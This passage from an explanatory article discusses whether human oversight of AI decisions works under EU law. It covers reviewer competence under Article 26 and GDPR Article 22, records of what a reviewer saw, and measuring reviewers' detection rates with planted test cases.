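Critics argue that these laws rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. In experiments, reviewers often miss the errors that matter, and a company can satisfy an inspector by putting a name on a form. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document their oversight often point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. A reviewer who approves everything may make matters worse, because the company can then blame the reviewer for the system's errors.

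The law already requires more than naming a reviewer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. European data protection regulators interpret the GDPR similarly, and do not count review by someone who has no power to change the decision as human involvement. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee pass the score on.

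These are good standards, but someone has to show that a particular reviewer meets them. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a discussion platform hosted by the European Commission, describes a doctor who overrules a confident AI recommendation. It asks whether the hospital could show six months later what the doctor saw, which version of the model made the recommendation and how confident the model was. The HeartSteps researchers needed most of this information and did not have it.

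Such records show that a reviewer had the chance to judge a case, but not how well they judged it. To measure that, an operator can mix in cases whose right answers it knows. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%, and the operator can use that rate to correct the limit from an audit sample. Reviewers who approve everything will catch none of the planted errors. The planted cases have to look like real ones, because people who recognise a test will take more care with it than with their ordinary work.
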